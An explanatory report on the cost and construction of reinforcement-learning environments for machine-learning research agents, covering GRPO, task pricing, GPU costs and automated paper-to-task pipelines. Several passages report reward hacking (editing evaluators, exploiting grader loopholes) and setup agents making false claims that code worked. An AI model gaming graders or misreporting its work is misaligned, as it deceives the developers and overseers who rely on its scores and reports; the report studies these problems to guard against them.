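# Building training environments for long-horizon machine learning research agents

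## What a training environment is and why machine learning research needs costly ones

Machine learning research agents are language models that do some of the work of a machine learning researcher, such as reading and changing a codebase, running experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The agent works inside a training environment, which consists of the files, tools, data and computing resources it can use. This environment is often a Docker container, a sealed package of software that behaves the same way on any machine.

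To give the model a goal, an environment needs a task, which is an instruction to reach some objective, and a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores a finished attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, found that people in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely. Some mean one container with one task in it, while others mean a whole collection. A single imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment more often holds one.

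### One cycle of training

Training repeats one cycle over and over. For an agent it goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a task and gives its prompt to the model.
2. The model writes an action, typically a command to run or an edit to a file. The environment carries it out and returns an observation, such as the program's output or an error message.
3. The model takes in everything so far and writes the next action. This goes on until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps. The complete attempt is a rollout.
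4. The grader scores the rollout.
5. The training program compares that score with the scores of other rollouts of the same task (together they form a group). It then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actions in the better rollouts become more probable and those in the worse ones less.

The slightly changed model then gets another task. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the update works when a rollout has many steps. It counts only the text that the model wrote and ignores what the environment sent back. The score arrives only once, at the end, perhaps after dozens of actions. If a rollout has one excellent edit and nine useless ones, the algorithm has to spread a single score over all ten.

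### Why a group needs both successes and failures

The usual rule for step 5 is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024. Older methods trained a second model to estimate what score to expect on a task. GRPO does without it and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If rollout *i* scored $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

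where $\mu$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout's actions more likely, a negative one less likely, and the size sets how hard the push is.

Take a group of eight rollouts on a task that pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
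| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every score equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for all eight attempts and the model learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in the version given in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The rows next to those show the opposite extreme. A lone success among eight gets more than twice the push of a success in an evenly split group, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the division by $\sigma$.

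Changing the GRPO formula doesn't make groups with identical scores useful for training. *Selective Rollout* (2026) finds the same problem in several variants of GRPO, since any baseline computed from such a group equals every score in it. *DAPO* (2025) runs more tasks than the update needs and discards the groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed. That works, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the discarded rollouts have already used compute, and instead tries to estimate a task's difficulty beforehand.

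A useful task is one that the current model sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Pass rates this low require large groups of rollouts. At 2%, a group of eight contains a success only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. Running 64 rollouts is a nuisance when each takes a minute, but it may use the whole budget when each takes an afternoon on a GPU (the kind of processor used to train neural networks).

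### What a task consists of

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, give a definition precise enough to build from. A task is a tuple

$$T = (q, d, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{V})$$

in which $q$ is the specification in ordinary language, $d$ describes the dataset, $\mathcal{C}$ is the starter code, including a working baseline for the agent to improve, and $\mathcal{V}$ is an evaluation procedure that maps any submission to a number. The agent has a fixed number of rounds. It may submit more than once, and its best submission counts.

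If an agent submits thirty times and keeps the best result, its score will partly reflect luck. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a development evaluator that the agent may consult as often as it likes and a separate held-out evaluator that determines the final score.

The need for mixed success bites hard on tasks of this sort. Cai and colleagues ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each of 555 machine-generated research tasks. It improved the baseline consistently on 175 of them, sometimes on 185, and never on the remaining 195, including 72 where it produced no valid solution at all. Suppose a grader paid only for beating the baseline. Then just the middle third of those tasks could teach GPT-5 anything through GRPO. (Cai and colleagues did not face this problem themselves, because they trained smaller models to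 imitate the successful attempts and left reinforcement learning for later.)

### A bug fix and a training run

Software repair fits the same four-part definition. The specification describes a bug, the starter code is a snapshot of a repository with some failing tests, and no dataset is necessary. The evaluation runs the tests to check that the failing ones now pass and the rest still do. This takes seconds and gives a yes-or-no answer.

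Now suppose that the instruction is to make a model learn faster. Nobody can tell whether a new learning-rate schedule helps by looking at the code, or at least not reliably. Someone has to train the model and measure it. Zhou and colleagues put the average at nearly 200 seconds for one execution of code on standard machine learning tasks, and the agent needs such executions throughout its work as well as at the end. They write the cost of one training example as proportional to

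$$N \cdot T_{max} \cdot c_{exec}$$

that is, rollouts in the group, times steps per rollout, times the cost of executing one step. With eight rollouts of twenty steps each, a two-second test suite comes to a little over five minutes of execution. At 200 seconds a step the total is almost nine hours, all for one task's contribution to one update. Running the eight rollouts side by side shortens the wait but takes eight times the machines.

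*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar et al., 2026) explains why the language model doesn't dominate the cost of training. A server can generate text for many rollouts in one batch, so an additional rollout adds little to the cost of generation. But each candidate solution needs its own sandbox, its own copy of the data in memory and its own GPU time, so execution cost doubles when the number of rollouts doubles.

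### One task from prompt to score

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small research-engineering task that several groups have since adopted. The agent gets code that trains a small language model on a single GPU and has to improve the result. Three files matter. The first prepares the text and contains the evaluation code, which the agent must not change. The second contains the model and its training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains the instructions. Every training run lasts five minutes regardless of what the agent changes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour.

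The measure is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. Counting by the byte keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

Jin and colleagues gave several agents this task. Their prompt states the goal (minimise validation bits per byte), the command that runs an experiment, and the one file the agent may edit. It also lists what the agent may not change, including the time budget, the amount of text in the evaluation and the function that computes the loss. An agent that could edit those could lower its bits per byte without improving the model. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial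 Training Recipes* (2026) applies the same rule to its three environments, where the editable code never includes the evaluator.

The agent then works alone. It reads the code for a model of roughly 50 million parameters, makes a change, waits five minutes, and gets a short summary with the loss, the peak memory use and the number of training steps completed. A run fails if it crashes, exhausts the GPU's memory, runs over time or prints no readable loss. The search ends after at most 48 hours, and the held-out evaluator then trains the chosen version twice more with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) and averages the two losses. The starting code scored 1.098. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reduced that to 1.083, Anthropic's Claude Code to 1.033, and Jin and colleagues' system, Arbor, to 1.028.

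Jin and colleagues compared agents but did not train any. To train one, a developer would run the same model on the task, say, eight times, negate each loss so that higher is better, and put the eight numbers into the GRPO formula.

One such rollout can take hours of GPU time. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports runs of the same task on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. A team of cooperating agents needed 34 experiments, or just under three hours of training, to reduce the loss from 0.998 to about 0.978. A single agent needed 65 experiments, or nearly five and a half hours. (The starting loss is lower than Jin and colleagues' 1.098, quite possibly because faster hardware gets through more training in five minutes; Karpathy warns that results do not carry over between machines.) When the single agent started from an already improved version, it ran 100 experiments,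 more than eight hours of training, and found nothing it could keep. A group of rollouts like that would be very expensive, and every one would score zero.

Scores of this kind are also noisy. Two runs of identical code with different seeds give slightly different losses, so Gao and colleagues repeated any gain small enough to be noise on a second seed before accepting it. GRPO has no such check, and because it divides by the standard deviation, eight losses that differ only by chance produce advantages as large as eight that differ because of real differences in the code. Yang and colleagues use a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, so small differences in loss at least produce small advantages.

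### Four costs

The builder of an environment first has to make the code run. Karpathy's task is about as convenient as research code gets, with one GPU, one editable file, one metric and few outside packages. The repository behind a typical paper may need particular versions of a dozen libraries, data that has since moved, and hardware that its instructions don't list. The builder has to solve these problems and then make the code run every time inside a container, which is part of why a single task can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

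Running experiments inside the environment also takes compute, and five minutes on one GPU is at the low end. Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge that also rewards low bits per byte, allows ten minutes on eight H100s, so one experiment can use sixteen times as much GPU time as one of Karpathy's.

Long rollouts cause problems of their own, even when compute is plentiful. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier work commonly gave an agent up to 24 hours for a task. A group of rollouts is complete only when the slowest one finishes. Until then, the developer can either leave the rest of the training system idle or keep updating the model and accept that the late rollouts will come from an out-of-date version.

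The last difficulty is grading. A validation loss is easy to measure, but even a clean metric becomes misleading once an agent has optimised against it for long enough. In another of Jin and colleagues' tasks, agents had to improve the control code of a second agent that solves command-line problems. Claude Code raised the pass rate by almost 17 percentage points on the development problems but by less than 2 on the held-out problems. A lot of research has no such metric, and a grader can't judge the value of an explanation or a new question from a log file. Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment, even though their environments mostly had tasks with a definite right answer.

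### The software feedback loop

These costs matter beyond any one company's training budget because of an idea called the software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software (training methods, model designs, the code around the model), and the better software yields better AI systems that improve it further. The loop needs agents that are good at machine learning research, and reinforcement learning on research tasks is one way to produce them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) treats research agents as a path to this kind of self-improvement and identifies experiments as the constraint, because agents can already propose them faster than anyone can run them. The roughly 2,600 experiment records in that study took more than 171,000 hours of H100 time, or around 65 hours each. A developer who trains research agents on live experiments pays for experiments both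 while the agents are learning to do research and when they later do it.

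## What one training task costs to build and to use

Somebody has to build a task once, and the developer then pays again every time a model attempts it. Over the task's life the bill comes to

$$L = B + R \times G \times (c_{model} + c_{GPU} + c_{grade})$$

where $B$ is the cost of building the task, $R$ the number of times that training uses it, and $G$ the number of rollouts in a group. The bracket holds the cost of one rollout: the tokens (word fragments) that the model processes, the GPU time that its experiments take, and the grading.

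Whether a developer buys a task or pays wages to build it in-house, $B$ includes a share of the environment's cost. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put an imitation website at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds only $100 to the cost of each. Research code rarely allows that saving, because its container usually holds one task, and $B$ for that task then includes the whole cost of making the code run.

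How many times a task gets used depends on how long it stays useful. Labs buy imitation websites once and keep them for later models, according to Kourabi and Patel, but individual tasks stop being useful. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A task that the model never solves may become useful later in training, so a developer has some reason to keep it.

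Hard tasks need larger groups, and hard research tasks also tend to take the longest per attempt. The group size $G$ and the cost of a rollout therefore tend to rise together, and the formula multiplies them.

### The argument that cheap tasks waste compute

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) used arithmetic of this kind to predict that labs would soon pay thousands of dollars for a single task. All three work at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, and their article ends with a job advertisement for engineers. They have an interest in high prices, but they give every number, so a reader can check the calculation.

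The estimate starts with the length of a rollout. An attempt at a problem from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software-repair tasks, used about 20,000 tokens. By August 2025, known frontier training tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year. Another year of that growth would bring the average to about 500,000 tokens.

For the price they use the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. They treat this as the real cost even to xAI, because GPUs that generate training rollouts could have served paying customers instead. A rollout then costs $7.50. With a group of 64, a size they take from the training of DeepSeek-R1, one use of one task costs

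$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

Labs use the same task in several research and production runs. Erdil and colleagues assume five uses, which they call conservative, bringing the total to $2,400.

They argue that a lab spending $2,400 to run a task gains little by buying a poor one for $100, since a poor task gives a weak or misleading training signal and wastes most of the $2,400. They expect spending on building and running each task to rise in proportion. With the 100,000-token rollouts of August 2025, using a task five times cost $480, which fits their claim that labs should already have been paying around $500 for a task. They forecast that this figure would reach a few thousand dollars for flagship models within about a year.

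In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argued similarly, without having seen the article by Erdil and colleagues, that a lab could reasonably spend the same order of magnitude on an environment as on the compute to train with it. But Greenblatt put the cost of a long software-engineering rollout at $0.10 to $1, while Erdil and colleagues put it at $7.50. When a commenter pointed out their article, Greenblatt replied that it overstated what the average environment would cost a year later, perhaps by ten times or more. The commenter objected that hard software tasks often run to millions of tokens. At two million tokens, the lifetime bill would be $9,600. Both may be right about different tasks, since a training run can mix a few very long ones with many short ones.

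The $15 price looks like the least certain number in the calculation. It includes the seller's margin, and it measures what the lab gives up only if customers would have bought those tokens at that price. If two-thirds of it were margin and the lab had spare capacity, the $2,400 would fall to $800. The price also changes over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of running a model of any given ability falls quickly. But a lab training its newest model won't get all of that saving, and longer rollouts may use up what it does get.

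### What labs pay for tasks

The best evidence on actual prices comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, at environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (newer, smaller model developers). Four others only reviewed the findings. Several interviewees agreed on a price of $200 to $2,000 per task. A founder of an environment company said $20,000 was rare but possible, and some especially complex software engineering tasks do reach that price.

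Eighteen people is a small sample of a secretive market, and founders have a reason to overstate prices. A neolab researcher gave the same range, which gives it some support. None of these prices is specifically for machine learning research tasks, which may well cost near the top of the range or more if a builder first has to get a difficult repository running.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other labs. Barber and Denain don't specify which kind of deal the $200 to $2,000 range refers to. If it refers to non-exclusive deals, a task sold exclusively would cost $800 to $10,000, and the same task could count as evidence for or against the Mechanize forecast depending on the contract.

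Taken at face value, the early 2026 prices fall short of that forecast. Only the top of the usual range comes near "a few thousand dollars". They are also well above what a tenfold overstatement would imply, which is a few hundred dollars at most, so Greenblatt's correction looks too strong for the upper half of the market. The interviews came out roughly midway through the forecast's year, however, and prices may have risen since. (They also repeat the $2,400 estimate of running costs, but they credit it to Mechanize, so it is still one estimate from one seller.)

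Figures for total spending are larger and say less about the price of a task:

- *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That was a discussion, and the sum that Anthropic went on to spend may differ.
- Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, by Barber and Denain's account. A neolab researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.
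- OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, Kourabi and Patel report. At $20,000 each, three hundred would cost $6 million.
- Fleet, an environment start-up, had revenue of about $60 million a year in April 2026, according to an estimate in Sacra's *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet*.

A billion dollars would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each or five million at $200 each. That sum is a small fraction of what the largest labs spend on research compute.

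### Adding GPU time

Erdil and colleagues considered software engineering tasks, and the only running cost they include is model tokens. A research-engineering task also has the cost of GPUs for the agent's experiments.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals from smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 per H100-hour on October 16, 2026. Advertised prices that week had a provisional median of $3.53. The monthly figures in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, which is steady by the industry's standards.

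Keep the group of 64 and the five uses, which make 320 rollouts over the task's life. At $2.74 an hour the GPU bill depends on the experiment as follows:

| Task | H100-hours per rollout | GPU cost per rollout | GPU cost of 320 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour on a seventh of a GPU | 0.14 | $0.39 | $125 |
| Karpathy's task, 65 experiments | 5.4 | $15 | $4,750 |
| Parameter Golf, 20 experiments | 27 | $73 | $23,400 |
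| Karpathy's task, 48 hours on one GPU | 48 | $132 | $42,100 |
| Eight hours on eight GPUs | 64 | $175 | $56,100 |

(A seventh is the smallest slice into which an H100 divides. Sixty-five experiments is what Gao and colleagues' single agent needed, and 48 hours was Jin and colleagues' limit. The 20 experiments for Parameter Golf are just an illustration.)

The bottom row costs almost 450 times as much as the top one, a far larger difference than the uncertainty in rental prices. At the advertised $3.53 an hour, the two rows cost $161 and $72,300. A lab with a long contract might pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 an hour for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, and at that price the rows cost $107 and $48,100. SemiAnalysis also found that on-demand capacity was sold out that spring. In such a shortage, a lab may be unable to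 rent another 20,000 GPU-hours at any listed price and have to take them from its other projects.

The rows for 65 and 20 experiments include only the time that experiments run. An agent also spends time reading logs and writing code, and if the environment reserves a GPU for the whole rollout, the developer pays for the GPU during that time too.

Including the model's tokens, at $7.50 per rollout, adds $2,400 to every row. The one-hour task then costs about $2,525, nearly all of it for tokens, while the eight-GPU task costs about $58,500, of which tokens are 4%. Token and compute costs are equal at around 2.7 H100-hours per rollout, or somewhere between two and 22 H100-minutes with Greenblatt's cheaper rollouts. Yang and colleagues' observation that execution dominates the cost of training therefore holds for most tasks with real training runs in them, but tokens could dominate for a developer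 who pays anything like API prices and keeps experiments tiny.

Automated grading adds little to the cost of a task. Jin and colleagues' final check, two extra five-minute training runs, would cost about 46 cents of H100 time per rollout, or $146 over 320 rollouts. Having an expert paid $100 an hour spend fifteen minutes grading each of the same 320 rollouts would cost $8,000, more than the GPU bill for Karpathy's task with 65 experiments.

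### When building costs more than running

Dividing the build cost by 320 gives the cost per rollout at which running a task becomes as expensive as building it. The last column converts this cost per rollout into H100 time, ignoring tokens and grading.

| Cost to build | Equivalent cost per rollout | Equivalent H100 time per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.63 | 14 minutes |
| $2,000 | $6.25 | 2.3 hours |
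| $20,000 | $62.50 | 23 hours |

A software repair task usually costs more to build than to use, at least if tokens are cheap. At $0.10 to $1 per rollout, 320 attempts cost $32 to $320, well below the $2,000 a lab might pay for the task. At $7.50 per rollout, the same attempts cost $2,400, which is more than the task itself even without a GPU.

Running a research task of any size costs more than building it. Even if the eight-GPU task cost $20,000 to build, a price that Barber and Denain's interviewees thought rare, building would account for only about a quarter of its lifetime cost.

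That conclusion leans on the 320 rollouts. An academic group that used the eight-GPU task once, with eight rollouts, would pay under $1,500 for GPUs and tokens together, and a $2,000 build would again be the larger item. Heavy reuse also spreads the build cost: over five uses a $2,000 task costs $400 a time. The compute bill has no such discount, because every new model has to make its own attempts. (Developers do get something more out of old rollouts. Kourabi and Patel report that they save the records and feed them into other stages of training.)

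### Whether better tasks make better use of compute

The Mechanize argument depends on the claim that task quality and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. A small model shows how much hangs on the strength of the effect. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget, each task costs $c$ to run, and a task that cost $b$ to build teaches the model an amount proportional to $b^{\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how much additional building money improves a task. If the lessons from different tasks simply add up, the lab learns most from its budget by spending

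$$b = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,c$$

on building each one. The best build cost is proportional to the running cost, just as Erdil and colleagues predict. The proportion, however, could be almost anything. With their $2,400 for $c$:

| $\alpha$ | Gain from doubling the build cost | Best build cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | $2,400 |
| 0.25 | 19% | $800 |
| 0.1 | 7% | $267 |

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a lab that buys $100 tasks learns less than half of what it could have learned for the same money. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the $100 tasks are close to ideal and the $2,400 ones waste nearly a third of the budget. Prices of $200 to $2,000 would be optimal for values of $\alpha$ from about 0.08 to 0.45, so market prices aren't enough to determine $\alpha$, even if labs buy wisely.

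The claim of complements is clearly right for the lowest-quality tasks, since a group of attempts that all get the same score wastes all its compute. If GPT-5 were the model in training and were rewarded only for beating the baseline, that would happen with 370 of Cai and colleagues' 555 tasks. One round of GRPO on all 555, at $480 each, would cost about $266,000, and $178,000 of that would be wasted. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that a lot of environments are useless because people generate buggy copies of websites and don't improve them.

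But a lab can avoid this without paying for hand-built tasks. It can generate many cheap ones, try each a few times and keep those with mixed results. Eight trial rollouts at $7.50 each cost $60. This filter is crude, since it will usually discard a task that the model solves 2% of the time, but it removes much of the waste for far less than $2,000. Kourabi and Patel describe automated pipelines that produce tens of thousands of coding tasks, and DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 tasks extracted from GitHub. At the interviewees' prices, a set that size would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Erdil and colleagues expected labs to move away from tasks made this way, and perhaps labs have done so for the hardest skills, but cheap tasks were evidently worth using to train a competitive model.

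The case for spending money on quality is much stronger for grader loopholes, which the filter can miss. If some rollouts find a loophole and others don't, the scores are mixed, so the task passes the filter and training rewards the model for exploiting the loophole. This is worse than wasting compute because it teaches the model to cheat. A founder told Barber and Denain that closing loopholes takes a great many iterations. A $100 budget seems unlikely to cover that much work.

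In a post, Greenblatt doubted a broader version of the claim, that labs had been scaling up reinforcement learning on poor environments and that AI progress would jump once they had good ones. Greenblatt thought better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would help to sustain the trend but not push progress above it. This is a judgement about the whole field, not a measurement of $\alpha$, but it is consistent with quality being worth paying for and with labs already paying for a fair amount of it.

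For research tasks, the running cost is high enough that even a small $\alpha$ justifies careful building. With $c$ at $58,500 and $\alpha$ at only 0.1, the best build cost is $6,500, more than three times the top of the usual price range. Besides improving the training signal, the builder can spend this money on reducing the running cost. If a few weeks of engineering made the eight-GPU experiment fit on one GPU without lengthening it, the lab would save about $49,000 over the task's life.

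## Turning papers and code repositories into runnable tasks

An experiment has to run before an engineer can make it cheaper, and the code behind a published paper often doesn't run. The researchers who wrote it only needed it to work on their own machines until the paper was finished, so the repository may be missing libraries or data that those machines already had.

### Why research code breaks

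Deep learning code depends on several layers of software. The driver controls the graphics card (GPU), and CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computation on its GPUs, runs on the driver. A framework such as PyTorch runs on CUDA and supplies the building blocks of neural networks. The paper's own code usually needs dozens of smaller packages as well. Each layer works only with certain versions of the others. If a repository lists PyTorch without a version number, the installer fetches the newest version, which may not work with a package last updated two years ago. Some packages also contain code that needs compiling for one exact pairing of PyTorch and CUDA versions.

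Getting the versions right may not be enough. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes academic code with missing scripts, file paths that exist only on the original computer, and undocumented preprocessing steps. Sometimes the builder has to piece together the command that produces the main result from the README, the PDF and comments in the code. Datasets and checkpoints (the saved weights of trained models) are usually too large for the repository, so the builder has to find them elsewhere.

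A missing preprocessing step is harder to detect than a missing package because it may lower the score without producing an error message. The builder then has to work out whether the setup is wrong or the paper's number was never reproducible. Li and colleagues remeasure every baseline because published results often differ from what the code produces on another machine.

### How often agents get it running

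Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEnvBench*, tested coding agents on exactly this job. They chose 44 machine learning repositories created since the start of 2024, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, and checked by hand that the code could run. The agent started in a clean container with two consumer GPUs and their drivers but no PyTorch and no CUDA development tools. It could install packages and add files, but not edit the repository's own code. When it finished, hidden tests tried the result at several levels:

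| Test | Repositories it applies to | Success rate of the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible run on a CPU | 29 | 52–59% |
| Framework can detect the GPU | 44 | 80–93% |
| Actual run on one GPU | 43 | 42–49% |
| Actual run on several GPUs | 32 | 34–38% |

The agents nearly always installed a framework that could detect the GPU, but about half the repositories then failed when they tried to run a computation. Sapiens, a vision project from Facebook's research group, is typical. Its training code depends on a package called mmcv, which installs and loads without errors. The training script then calls a part of mmcv that is missing unless it has been compiled for the installed versions of PyTorch and CUDA. Two of the agents spent 10 to 12 minutes on Sapiens and built environments of nearly 12 gigabytes, but both failed because that part was missing.

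Compiled extensions were one common cause of failure. Logging tools that the training script insists on were another, and some repositories turned out to need a second framework, such as JAX, alongside PyTorch. More effort didn't obviously help. One agent used about 957,000 tokens per repository and another about 48,000, and they succeeded equally often on several GPUs. (They ran different models in different software, so this is weak evidence about effort as such.)

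Three of the four agents also made between 16 and 20 false claims each, mostly that some capability worked when the hidden test showed it didn't. They tended to infer this from a clean installation log without running the code. OpenAI's Codex made only four false claims, partly because it left a field blank when unsure. A builder who relied on the agent's own report would therefore put broken environments into training, where every rollout fails for reasons unrelated to research.

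These agents date from late 2025 and the best agents are now considerably stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date, though the list of obstacles should stay relevant for longer. The tests were also lenient in that they only required the code to run in its smallest configuration, not to reproduce the paper's result.

### From a repository to a measured baseline

AutoSOTA divides the setup among several agents. The first sorts conference papers by type and keeps those that present a new method. It looks for a GitHub link in the paper, follows project websites where necessary, and copies the repository. A language model then judges from the abstract, the file list and the README whether the repository actually contains the code. Before downloading any datasets or checkpoints, the agent lists each one the code needs, with its address and size. AutoSOTA then excludes papers whose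 downloads are too large or of unknown size.

An initialization agent then works in a fixed order. It builds a container, checks that the GPU is visible and the Python and PyTorch versions are compatible, finds the training and evaluation scripts, and recovers the settings used for the paper's main result. The agent may write missing scripts and repair file paths, but it must not change the evaluation or the data split.

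When something breaks, a repair agent must check a store of known errors and fixes before trying a new fix of its own. The same errors recur across papers, so a fix that worked once will often work again. Another agent monitors the whole process for loops, such as repeated attempts at the same failing installation, and tells the other agents to change approach or give up.

AutoSOTA produces a container, a command that runs the experiment and a measured baseline score, which are much of what a task needs. Li and colleagues built it to improve on published methods, not to train agents, so someone would still have to write instructions for a newcomer and add a test that the agent can't see.

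### From a paper to a finished task

Two other projects from 2026 also automate those steps, without requiring the original code. In RSI-Forge, the agents write a new implementation from the paper. In Scientist World, they use the released code if there is any and otherwise start from scratch.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Forge*, work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Their pipeline has three agents and goes as follows:

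1. The author agent turns the paper's problem into a task. It writes the instructions, a starting solution, code that generates the data, and a grader with separate development and held-out test sets.
2. The reviewer agent, which doesn't share the author's context, checks that a newcomer could understand the task and that the grader measures the stated objective. Scripts check that differences in score are larger than the variation between repeated evaluations.
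3. The reproducer agent receives the paper and everything that a future solver will receive, but not the author's own implementation or the test data. It implements the paper's method within the solver's limits. If its held-out score doesn't beat the starting solution, the environment fails.
4. A final test starts the environment, submits a solution and grades it.

After a failure the author agent gets up to three chances per stage to repair the environment.

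One of the finished tasks is to estimate the state of a simulated weather system from noisy observations of half its components. The starting solution has an error of 1.786, the reproduced method 1.390, and an idealised target 1.156. Scores run from 0 at the starting solution to 1 at the target, so the paper's method gets

$$\frac{1.786 - 1.390}{1.786 - 1.156} \approx 0.63$$

Step 3 shows that at least one improvement exists and fits within the budget. It can't show that the model being trained will find one, because the model won't have the paper that the reproducer had.

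*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, which turns each paper into an environment through nine rounds of work by successive agents in a shared folder. Three reproducers implement the method and run it. Three designers write the problem statement and rules and prepare a visible and a hidden evaluation. A packager makes sure everything can be rebuilt from a fresh copy, and two verifiers audit the outcome. Each agent ends by declaring which milestone it has reached, and the next agent begins by checking that claim. Unsupported work goes back to an earlier round. To pass, the environment must run the paper's own method, possibly on a smaller scale, and get a result in the same direction as the paper's main finding.

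Task designers have to describe the problem without giving away the solution. One environment comes from a paper showing that transformers (the usual architecture of language models) can train without normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The agent has to find out whether such a network can train accurately with those layers removed or replaced, and the instructions leave out the paper's replacement. The model must also stay within 5% of the reference size, so that the agent can't succeed simply by making it bigger.

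RSI-Forge's main run used one model, Claude Opus 5, in all three roles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate contexts don't make the agents' errors independent. Lu and colleagues rotated models from four developers to reduce shared blind spots, which seems sensible. Neither group measured how much its arrangement helped.

### Yield and cost

| | Scientist World | RSI-Forge, main run |
|---|---|---|
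| Papers screened | 124,816 | 10,800 |
| Papers judged suitable | 8,987 | 2,117 |
| Papers chosen or attempted | 1,000 | 213 |
| Environments accepted | 1,000 | 180 |
| Median tokens per environment | 28 million (input only) | 170 million |

RSI-Forge turned 85% of the papers it attempted into environments. The run stopped once it had 180, leaving about 1,900 other suitable papers unattempted. Of those 180 environments, 79% needed at least one repair. A second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol produced 30 more, for a total of 210.

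Scientist World released as many environments as it chose papers, so either every paper worked or substitutes replaced the ones that didn't. A 100% yield would be surprising for research code, even code chosen for being easy, and would probably be partly due to lenient checks. The checks did catch some problems, since a later agent sent work back at least once in 37% of the environments. AutoSOTA's best-known figure, 105 papers improved at about five hours each, counts only successes, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

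Scientist World's building agents used a median of 0.4 GPU-hours per paper and 2,286 in total. At the $2.74 an hour quoted earlier for an H100, the median paper cost about $1.10 and all thousand papers cost about $6,300. These are rough estimates because the work ran on a mixture of A100, H100 and H200 GPUs.

Tokens probably cost more than GPUs, though these dollar amounts are also inferences. If input tokens cost $5 per million, or $0.50 per million when cached from the previous turn, then 28 million would cost between $14 and $140, depending on how many were cached. For RSI-Forge, 99.6% of the input was cached, so 170 million tokens would cost around $85, plus an unknown amount for output tokens, which are more expensive. Even if all 170 million were charged at $15 per million, the output price that Erdil and colleagues assumed, the total would be $2,550.

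An automated pipeline may well build a research task for less than the $200 to $2,000 that labs reportedly pay for one. The pipeline's cost here excludes failed attempts, expert review and its developers' salaries. Building could then be a small part of the total cost even for modest tasks, since 320 rollouts at one H100-hour each cost about $880. The price comparison is only meaningful if the pipeline's tasks are good enough to train on.

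### What the checks miss

The defects that RSI-Forge's pipeline caught show how easily a check can pass for the wrong reason. A language model classified the passages in which the author agent fixed something. Two-thirds of them involved a check that couldn't detect the failure it was meant to catch, and just over half involved a check that inspected a different copy of the code from the one being graded. In 37%, a solution could gain points without doing the intended work.

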